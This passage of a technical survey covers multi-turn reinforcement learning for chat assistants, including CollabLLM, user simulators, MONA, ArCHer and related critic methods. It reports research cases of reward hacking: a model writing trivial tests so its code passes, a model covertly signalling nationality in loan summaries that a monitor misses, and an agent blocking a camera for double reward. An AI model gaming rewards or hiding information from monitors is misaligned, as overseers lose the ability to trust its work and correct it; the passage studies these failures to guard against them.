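| Future 3 | 0.22 − 0.13 + 0.30 = 0.39 | 0.26 − 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.57 |
| Average of the futures | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The question scores lower at first because there is no document to evaluate. Two turns later, the user who received the draft has read a long text and asked for a rewrite, while the user who answered the question has a draft close to what they wanted. In the third future, the question annoys the user, but it still scores higher on average. About two thirds of its lead comes from the interactivity rating, so the result depends a good deal on how highly the judge rates questions. Without that rating, the question would still score higher, by 0.22 to 0.09.

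In a similar programming example from Wu and colleagues, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as deleting common words. The trained model asked about these choices first. An LLM judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate answer. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the immediate answer was wrong and the question contained no code. With look-ahead, the question scored far higher, especially with a window of two or three turns.

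Each score takes a lot of computation. Three futures of two turns each make six simulated turns, and each turn includes a message from the simulated user and a reply from the assistant. Comparing two replies takes up to 12 simulated turns, and doing so at every turn of a five-turn conversation takes up to 60. The training set for articles had 2,303 turns, so comparing two candidate replies at each would have taken up to 27,636 simulated turns. A trained critic could estimate the same average without simulating anything.

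Averaging rewards over three simulated conversations also gives a noisy estimate. In the article data, the replies chosen for training averaged a reward of 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, as it was with the estimate for NJFun's policy.

### What the training achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. They first generated conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant, scored several replies at each turn, and paired the better and worse ones for DPO. They then continued DPO on the model's own replies. For comparison, they prompted the original model to ask clarifying questions.

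| | Untrained | Untrained, told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Articles: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Articles: tokens written by the assistant | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Programming: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Interactivity doubled, but the reward included a judge's rating of interactivity, with the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The doubling therefore mainly shows that the model learned what the reward encouraged. The gains in task success are smaller but better evidence of a benefit. However, the prompt alone produced more than half of the BLEU gain, and in mathematics the 32% relative improvement over the prompted model amounts to only eight more correct answers out of 200.

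An experiment with articles gives more direct evidence for looking ahead. Wu and colleagues compared versions trained with windows of one, two and three turns against versions whose replies were scored immediately. Longer windows generally helped, and a window of two balanced performance and computation well. One of the immediate versions used all the same reward terms, with $w = 0$, and still did worse than the versions with look-ahead, so the benefit didn't come only from adding the interactivity rating.

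The model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. When Wu and colleagues gave questions about short stories to the version trained on programming, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 10% for the untrained model.

In the final test, 201 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which some found repetitive. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

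This is much stronger evidence than the interactivity score, because people judged the conversations and documents. But the set-up suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants had written notes about their topic beforehand, and were told not to paste them all in at once and to make an effort to answer the assistant's questions. Someone who normally begins by fully describing what they want would benefit less.

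### Changing only the simulated user

A reward based on simulated conversations depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the assistant and changing only the simulator. Every simulator in the main comparison was a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

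The simplest simulator played a user by following a prompt taken from Wu and colleagues. Models that play users this way tend to be more cooperative, predictable and articulate than real people, and they almost never end the conversation. The most realistic simulator learned from about 269,000 real conversations in WildChat. Given the conversation so far and a summary of the user's goal, it learned to predict the user's next message or that the user would leave. In one of these conversations, ChatGPT explained at length how to convert a website to a PDF, and the user replied, "Can you do that for me?"

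Suh and colleagues trained the assistants with GRPO on conversations of up to five turns. Two LLM judges scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and every reply in it received the average of the two scores. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight processors.

They then recruited 283 people to do the same three kinds of writing that Wu and colleagues had used. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants and chose the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from there.

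| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against trained with role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference, although it had substantially raised the assistant's reward. The confidence interval is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. Training with the learned simulator produced a clear but moderate gain.

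Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat conversations. The assistant writes one reply to each task, and LLM judges check the reply against a list of about 11 items.

| Simulated user during training | Checklist items met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
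| The same, with varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned from real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Each step towards realism helped. The learned simulator had an advantage on WildBench, which comes from the same service as its training data, but it also did best in the user study, where it had no such advantage. Its lead over simple role-playing was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming. This makes sense if those tasks depend more on getting the answer right than on how the user behaves.

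A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real messages. As the learned simulator grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, the share of items met rose from 60.7% to 61.5% and then 64.8%. Replacing the best role-playing simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 57.5% and 59.2%, neither significantly different from the original 57.7%. A more capable model writes more fluently, but that doesn't make it write more like a hurried person with a half-formed request.

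Testing with the role-playing simulator also made the assistant trained with it look better than it was. In that test, it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 88.7. With a second learned simulator, based on other conversations and not used to train either assistant, they scored 73.0 and 82.8 respectively.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. It wrote single replies at various points in real conversations, and the same judges scored each reply immediately. On WildBench, this assistant beat all the role-playing versions and roughly tied with the one trained on the learned simulator, though WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In full conversations with the second learned simulator, it scored 80.9, behind the 82.8 of the assistant trained on the learned simulator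 but well ahead of every role-playing version. Compared with scoring single replies to real people, training on whole simulated conversations helped a little when the simulated user was realistic and gave worse results when it wasn't.

### Why both results can hold

Wu and colleagues used a role-playing simulator and found that people preferred the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues reused the simulator's prompt but found no improvement. Both studies tested people on the same kinds of writing, but they differed in almost every other important way.

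CollabLLM scored each reply separately, using a reward that compared the finished work with a reference, penalised length and rated interactivity. Suh and colleagues gave the whole conversation one score, based only on a judge's view of helpfulness. If the simulated user is unrealistically polite, such a judge may rate almost anything that keeps the conversation going smoothly as helpful, but a comparison with a fixed article still penalises the wrong article. The fixed goal may therefore have protected CollabLLM from some of its simulator's faults.

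CollabLLM was also trained on writing tasks much like those in its user study, whereas the other assistants were trained on general WildChat requests. Its first training stage used replies from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, so part of its gain over the untrained model could come from imitating GPT-4o. That wouldn't explain why look-ahead did better than immediate scoring in the separate comparison of rewards.

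The studies also asked people different things. Wu and colleagues collected ratings every few turns and at the end, and measured how long people spent. In the later study, people chose between two replies side by side, which may favour a finished draft over a useful question. This method could therefore miss some of what a model learns from CollabLLM, but it did detect the benefit of a better simulator.

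The null result therefore shows that talking to a role-playing model isn't enough by itself to make an assistant better with people, but it isn't a failed replication of CollabLLM. To find out how much of CollabLLM's improvement comes from its reward, someone would have to train an assistant with each combination of the two rewards and two simulators. CollabLLM might well do better with a more realistic simulated user. A simulator that has the finished article can answer any question about it, but a person with a rough idea often can't, so an assistant trained on that simulator may learn to ask people about decisions they haven't made.

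### The case against looking far ahead

Even with a more realistic simulator, rewarding later results would give a model more steps in which to earn the reward, and so more ways to earn it in unintended ways. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes reward hacks that need only one step from those that need several. Flattering someone, for example, takes one reply. In a multi-step hack, an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one that collects the reward. Such plans are harder to detect, and a model much more capable than its overseers might find some they couldn't understand.

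MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the return, MONA trains each action to increase only the reward for the current step, plus an approval score from an overseer who judges how useful the action will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_i^I + r_i^A$$

$r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is the approval. The model can still learn multi-step plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea. The overseer must not base the approval on what happened afterwards. Scoring one reply at a time, as InstructGPT's labelers did, is close to this arrangement.

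In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the ten tests it passed, and the test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

Suppose that thorough tests score 0.9 and the program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training adds a tenth of the test score to the pass rate, giving 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. At the first step, MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08, so it favours thorough tests. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training likewise achieved the higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did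 better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that the right answer matched nationality every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with identical figures it stressed her "extremely low disposable income". Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been using finances alone, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in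 an application made no difference.

The third experiment used a grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. The program could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera with a box. A program that planned one step at a time, guided by approval, pushed in one box as intended. Programs that planned further ahead blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but at some intermediate planning horizons it still finished without blocking the camera.

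### Approval from simulated futures

CollabLLM's simulated futures resemble a further test that Farquhar and colleagues ran on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the accuracy of that decision was used as the approval for the summary. This was still one-step training, since the model received no reward from its own later actions. The model still learned to put hidden hints about nationality in the summary, because the frozen copy used them in its decisions.

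Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results. They rank kinds of approval by how much each depends on results. In one of the least safe, the AI finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer scores the outcome. If the simulator is perfect, this creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. CollabLLM fits the description of this simulator-based approval because, in its later training, the assistant itself writes the simulated future replies.

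The danger is limited for CollabLLM because it looks only two turns ahead. The article the user wants is also fixed, so the assistant can't raise its task score by persuading the user to want something easier. It could still raise its interactivity rating, for example by leaving a draft slightly unfinished so that there is more to discuss. The risk would be greater with companion chatbots, because their users have no fixed goal and the assistant can influence what they want.

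The shopping experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, since customers who judged the chatbot by foresight rewarded lies, and learning the outcome corrected their judgments. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the experiment and regard deceiving a customer as a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. They would rather improve the overseer's judgment than use outcomes, at least for future superhuman systems. The disagreement is partly about which mistake is more likely. An overseer can approve the wrong answer because they lack a fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Outcomes are unreliable when the model can influence how people measure them, as with a program that writes its own tests. A shop has little reason to give up outcomes if it can check them against its own product list.

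### What shortsightedness costs

MONA keeps a program from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned it. If the approval comes from accurately predicting how well an expert would do from each point, a program trained with MONA should do at least as well as that expert, but one trained in the ordinary way on a correct reward could do better. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where developers can usually still notice reward hacking and correct it.

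In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, the interviewer questions whether the method is as safe as the experiments suggest. In the programming task, the judge's instructions mention only whether tests are valid and correct. Trivial tests can be correct, so training with MONA should not have discouraged them. Lindner answers that the judge, a language model, probably also scored more thorough tests higher, as a person would. That's plausible, but he and his colleagues didn't run the experiment with a judge that scored only correctness. MONA works only if approval favours the better action at least slightly. If trivial tests had scored 0.9 and thorough ones 0.8, because simple tests are easier to get right, MONA would have taught the model to write trivial ones.

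Filan also raises an argument that Richard Ngo made in 2020. To judge whether an action will be useful, an overseer has to imagine the future, and they may misjudge what they imagine. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer can tell from the first paragraph that it will sell well, but not that it will be propaganda. If they approve the paragraph, they reward the first step of a harmful plan. Filan thinks overseers are safest if they either fully understand how the success will come about or don't foresee it at all.

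Lindner agrees that this can happen, especially when approval comes from something like a prediction market, where some traders may recognize that a plan will succeed without caring how. He expects it to be uncommon when a person simply thinks a plan through. Both positions rest on intuition about how people judge plans, and the three experiments don't show which is right, because language models or formulas provided the approval rather than people.

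Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the loss in performance may be smaller than the Move 37 example suggests. He points out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. People needed to see about ten moves of play to appreciate some of the surprising openings that programs played later. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner thinks such a program could become much better than its overseer, because people can recognise good ideas that they would never have had. He often sees this when he reviews students' research proposals. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to approval that a model learns.

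### How far a chatbot should look ahead

Developers can choose any horizon from one step to the whole conversation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest training on the rewards for a fixed number of steps and using approval for everything after that. A longer horizon usually makes a model both more capable and more likely to cheat, but there are exceptions. In a small problem they construct, a program that looks one step ahead scores 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91 because the second step looks good but leads to a terrible outcome.

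Suh and colleagues give a separate reason to keep simulations short. As training changes the assistant, conversations become less like the simulator's training data, and the simulator's messages become less realistic. They suggest starting from various points in real conversations and simulating only a few turns from each. But a simulation that is too short may end before the benefit of a clarifying question appears.

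In an ordinary writing conversation, the user answers a question in the next message and then sees the improved draft. A two-turn window covers this, which may be why it worked well for CollabLLM. MONA suggests a way to reward the same question without a window. A developer could show people the two replies about giving up a car and ask which is more likely to lead to a good article, instead of which is better as it stands. Most people could probably see why it helps to ask who will read the article.

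## Agents that learn to predict the outcome after each reply

A critic learns from earlier conversations how similar ones tend to end, so it can score a reply without the simulated continuations that CollabLLM needs. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic to predict the outcome after each whole reply and used its predictions to reward that reply's tokens.

They split the work this way because neither tokens nor whole replies suit both jobs. Ten replies of 64 tokens contain 640 choices, and a critic that works token by token has to carry the final result back through all of them. A critic that works reply by reply needs only ten steps. The policy still writes one token at a time because there are far too many possible replies to choose among.

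### Learning from the next prediction

The simplest way to train a critic is to wait for the end of each conversation and move every prediction towards the result. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead corrects each prediction using the one made a turn later. The error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the return that the critic predicts at turn $t$. Suppose the critic gives a player a 30% chance of winning a guessing game, and 60% after the next question and answer. With no reward in between and $\gamma = 1$, the error is 0.3. The later prediction is usually better informed, so training moves the earlier one part of the way towards it, perhaps from 0.30 to 0.33. Predictions near the end of a game tend to become accurate first, and the improvement then spreads back to earlier turns. NJFun's Q-values carried the final score backwards in a similar way,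 but by counting visits to a few dozen states. ArCHer's critic is a language model, so it can apply what it learned from one conversation to another with different wording.

The critic makes two kinds of prediction. $V(s)$ is the expected return before the agent has chosen a reply, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after a particular reply $a$. Training reduces the squared error

$$\big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]\big)^2$$

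where $s'$ is the conversation once the other party has answered. It also moves $V(s)$ towards the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the replies that the current policy writes.

The advantage of a reply is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The policy writes a reply token by token and receives the advantage as its reward at the end, much as the Reddit policy received its reward model's score. Training then makes every token in the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This step needs no response to the reply, so the policy can train on stored conversations. The critic can learn from them too, whereas PPO discards its conversations after each round of updates.

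### Credit in a four-turn game

In an invented game, a player has four turns to find the hidden word "violin". The policy wins 20% of its games, so the critic's prediction starts at 0.2. Over the four turns, it changes to 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0.

| Turn | What happens | Prediction afterwards | Credit from the critic | Credit from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether it is alive; the answer is no | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
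| 2 | Asks whether it is a musical instrument; the answer is yes | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 3 | Asks again whether it is alive; the answer is no | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 4 | Guesses "violin", correctly | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

An outcome reward gives all four turns equal credit. The win scores 1 and the average game scores 0.2, so each reply gets +0.8 (or +2 under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of 0.4). The critic's credits add up to 0.8 across the four turns, but the player loses credit for wasting the third.

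These credits still include luck. The final guess gets the most credit, although the player may have just picked one of several likely instruments. If "violin" is right in 40% of the games that reach this point, its Q-value is 0.4, the same as the prediction before the guess, so its advantage is zero. ArCHer trains the policy with this advantage, so a lucky guess gets no extra credit once the Q-values are accurate.

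### ArCHer's results

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a detective text adventure, the simulated shop WebShop and three guessing games. In Twenty Questions, a small language model answers yes or no to questions about a hidden word chosen from a list of 157, and the player loses a point for every turn that doesn't end the game. Of the other two guessing games, one used a list of ten words and the other a list of 100 cities.

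ArCHer did better than the other methods on every task except the detective game, where it tied with the best of them. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average score in Twenty Questions to just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The often-quoted hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from this comparison, so it applies to one game at one fairly low score. Another method imitated the best 10% of its recent games and soon stopped improving. A third used a critic to pick the best of five replies from a policy that never changed, much as Chai's app picked from four. It improved faster than ArCHer at first but usually ended with a lower score.

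Most of these experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. After training with ArCHer, it beat GPT-3.5 at the shopping task, though that comparison is now only of historical interest. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned the ten-word game much faster than GPT-2. The method still needed thousands of interactions, and Zhou and colleagues note that a system learning from live conversations with people might have only about 100 interactions to learn from.

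### Later critics for whole turns

By 2025, many developers had dropped critics in favour of GRPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) returned to PPO in *Turn-PPO*, with a critic that makes one prediction per turn. They argue that a token-level critic has to learn two very different kinds of change. Within a reply, each step adds one token, but between replies a whole message or web page arrives at once. The table shows average rewards in WebShop and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

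| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, critic per token | PPO, critic per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Having a critic mattered most, since training with GRPO, which has none, collapsed in three of the five settings. In the WebShop run with reasoning, Li and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing how GRPO scaled rewards, removing the penalty for drift and using more varied questions, but the more varied questions only delayed it. Moving the critic from tokens to turns helped clearly in Sokoban and very little in WebShop, and neither task involves talking to a person.

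Turn-PPO doesn't rely only on the next prediction. It adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

The credit depends entirely on the critic's next prediction if $\lambda$ is 0 and on how the conversation ended if $\lambda$ is 1. In the guessing game, with $\gamma = 1$, the repeated question gets −0.2 when $\lambda$ is 0 and +0.4 when it is 1. At 0.9, the value Li and colleagues preferred, it gets +0.34. If the critic's predictions were right, all three settings would average −0.2 over many games. A high $\lambda$ makes credit noisier but less dependent on the critic.

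Working with turns makes this setting usable. A factor of 0.99 leaves 97% of a reward after three turns, but only about two billionths after 2,000 tokens. Li and colleagues therefore had to keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 for the token-level critic.

Looking only one turn ahead can also give credit to the wrong step. In *TRACE*'s example, an agent searches the web and then opens a page. The search returns only links, so the estimated chance of a correct answer may not jump until the agent opens the page. TRACE therefore looks several steps ahead and adds the resulting turn credit to GRPO's outcome score. *VETTA* (2026) uses one critic to predict values for both turns and tokens, and achieves higher overall success rates than methods with and without critics on four benchmarks.

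### Turn scores learned from outcomes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, get turn scores from final outcomes without needing a critic. Their method, ITPO, trains a second copy of the policy, $\pi_\phi$, alongside a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of reply $k$ is

$$R^k = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token } t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token } t)}$$

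so a reply scores well if the second copy finds it more likely than the reference model does. Training adjusts the copy until the scores of all the replies in a conversation, added together, predict how well the conversation turned out. Individual token scores were erratic, and words such as "with" and "please" could rank high at one point in training and low at another. The totals for whole replies settled quickly.

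A normalised version uses these totals to divide the outcome reward among the replies:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{R^k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R^j/\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 1$ and invented scores of 0.5, 1.0, −0.5 and 1.5 for the guessing game, the four turns receive 17%, 29%, 6% and 47% of the reward. The repeated question still receives some reward, because every turn gets a positive share of a win. GRPO then subtracts the average reward for the same turn in other conversations, which can make the repeated question's credit negative.

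The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with simulated users on three tasks. The user is a student who reveals a mathematics problem bit by bit, a writer who has a particular article in mind, or a patient who describes symptoms so that the model can make a diagnosis and recommend treatment.

| Training method | Tutoring: correct answers | Writing: BLEU | Medical: diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 25.0 | 25.5 |
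| PPO with a critic, outcome reward | 26.8% | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| PPO with a critic, normalised ITPO scores | 27.2% | 45.2 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.4% | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| GRPO, normalised ITPO scores | 31.1% | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Turn scores helped with and without a critic. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic didn't help on these tasks, because varied users make the expected outcome hard to learn. That is clearest in the medical task, but in the writing task, the best result came from using the critic and turn scores together.

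Three experts also picked the best and worst reply in each of 32 tutoring, writing or medical conversations. The normalised scores agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the conversations and judged them directly, agreed with 58.

### When the critic is wrong

The main objection to critics is that the policy learns to exploit their mistakes. If a critic overrates confident replies, training makes the policy more confident. Each prediction is also trained toward the next one, so an error late in a conversation can spread to earlier turns, and errors can build up more in long conversations.

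Critics make mistakes. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that critics for reasoning models often fail to follow changes in value within a response. In the guessing game, a critic that stayed at 0.2 until the last turn would give all the credit to the final guess. The paper's remedy was to train the critic on a few widely spaced points, which gives some support to predicting once per turn. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines an auction-bidding program. Near the winning price, the program's critic ranked losing bids above winning ones. Its policy could then drift towards bids that earned nothing, and smaller training steps would not have corrected the ranking. This diagnosis comes from a single run on a task very different from conversation.

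ArCHer failed when Zhou and colleagues trained it only on stored games of Twenty Questions. Its average score fell to −20, the worst possible, while a policy that imitated the same games scored −16.8. ArCHer's policy had moved towards replies missing from the data, where the critic's values were unreliable, and it never played a new game that could have exposed the mistake. A version that kept the policy closer to the stored replies scored −14.1.

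The collapse shows why the objection is weaker when training continues with new conversations. If the critic overrates a reply, the policy uses it more often, those conversations go badly, and the critic learns from them. This correction takes time, so a critic does the most harm at the start. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that an untrained critic made the policy collapse immediately, and that training the critic first prevented this. It also reports that when a task was cut off early, assuming no further reward worked better than using the critic's estimate of the remaining reward.

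Developers can also reduce the effect of one critic's overestimates by training two critics and using the lower of their predictions, as ArCHer does. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error in a token-level critic's advantages can be larger than a reply-level critic's by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6.

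*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a limit for turns. If the critic is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ and every conversation of $T$ turns reaches its real end, its mistakes distort the credit at turn $t$ by at most

$$\epsilon\,(1-\lambda^{T-t})$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, this is 27% of $\epsilon$ for the first reply of a four-turn conversation and 99% for the first reply of a fifty-turn conversation. The distortion of any one reply's credit therefore never exceeds $\epsilon$, but it affects more replies in a longer conversation, and the guarantee that training improves the policy weakens. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the distortion but brings back the noise of judging every reply by the final result.

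On this evidence, critic error justifies training the critic before the policy and continuing to collect new conversations, but not giving up on critics. It's less clear whether this holds with real users, because all these tests used programs or simulated people. They wouldn't reveal a critic that overrates replies people find hard to check. Zhang advises comparing a critic's predictions with the actual outcomes of continuing from the same point. Even a perfect critic can only predict the reward it was trained on. If that reward is a rating the customer gives before delivery, the critic will give credit to the false claim that earned the rating.

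### When people can only compare whole conversations

ArCHer needs a number for each outcome, but people often find it easier to say which of two conversations went better. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) train on comparisons of whole conversations rather than single replies, because a reply's value can depend on what comes later. For example, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but turn out to be part of a successful negotiation.

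Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), first trains a model to predict which of two finished conversations a judge would prefer. The policy then has two conversations from the same opening, and the model compares them. A critic learns, for each turn, the chance that the current conversation will beat another one by the same policy. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the Q-value is

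$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{this conversation is preferred to another})\big]$$

At the start this chance averages 50%, because the policy is competing with itself. A reply that raises it to 70% gets positive credit. MTPO doesn't need a fixed score for each conversation, so it can handle circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Shani and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher and student. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. When the teacher had 770 million parameters, Gemini preferred conversations from a variant of MTPO to those from a policy trained on single-reply preferences 72% of the time. With 3 billion parameters, it did so over 90% of the time. A stronger baseline compared pairs of replies by playing both conversations to the end. It also lost to the MTPO variant, perhaps because those comparisons became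 outdated as the policy changed. The judge's instructions emphasised clarity, enthusiasm and participation, and nobody tested what a real student would have learned.

In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to get the highest price. MTPO trained on preferences scored 58.6 on price, about the same as the 58.4 from training on the price itself. Ordinary RLHF, which turned the same kind of preferences into a reward, scored 53.2.

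Comparisons between whole conversations can also provide scores for single replies. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model with DPO to favour the better conversation in each pair, then scores each reply by how much more likely it is under this model than under the previous policy. In simulated social situations where each participant has a private goal, this improved goal completion by up to 14% when the model talked to itself and 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged whether the goals had been met.

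Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid the critic altogether. Their method, REFUEL, returns to a random turn in a simulated conversation and writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$. The policy and simulated user finish both conversations, and a reward model scores each as a whole. Training then fits the policy to the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right) \approx r - r'$$

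If the conversations score 0.7 and 0.2 and $\eta$ is 1, the first reply should become $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely relative to the second. The conversations are identical before these two replies, so on average the difference in score measures the effect of the choice of reply. A single pair can still be misleading, because one conversation may have gone better by luck.

REFUEL also generates the earlier turns with the current policy. Many methods instead train on the last reply of existing conversations, so the policy never trains on conversations shaped by its own earlier replies. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's replies to those of the starting model, Llama-3-8B.

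| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on the last reply only | 56.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% |

The model trained on last replies lost its advantage as conversations went on, while the one trained with REFUEL kept it. REFUEL's lead over the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at turn 5 is too small to be sure of with 500 test conversations, and Llama-3.1-70B also simulated the user. A second experiment used questions from existing datasets, including one of questions that people had asked. REFUEL again had the highest win rates, but the questions were fixed in advance, so a better answer couldn't change what the user asked next.

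## Sales agents rewarded for rare sales

A critic can pass credit for a sale back to the replies that led to it. But a company that sells by phone also wants its agent to speak fluently and make no false promises, and a sale is weak evidence of either. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent with rewards for sales and for these other qualities. Their method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), puts the two kinds of reward on the same scale before adding them. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese services company.

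Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where only 319 of 59,316 conversations with human sales staff led to a payment. If an agent sold at that rate and GRPO compared eight conversations at a time, 96% of the groups would contain no sale, and the policy would learn nothing about selling from them. Scores for individual replies give the policy something to learn from in those groups.

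### Two rewards of different sizes

DuCA's session reward arrives at the end of a call:

$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha C - \beta V$$

$C$ is 1 if an LLM judge decides that the customer intends to buy, and 0 otherwise. $V$ measures violations such as prohibited terms and false promises, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Simple rules give each reply a turn score of up to 1 for being close to 30 tokens long, or −2 if it is both too repetitive and too close to a stock sales script.

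If the two rewards are simply added, the larger one can swamp the smaller. In an invented example, an agent phones four café owners to sell advertising, and each owner asks the price. A sale scores 10, and the agent's reply about the price scores between −1 and 1.

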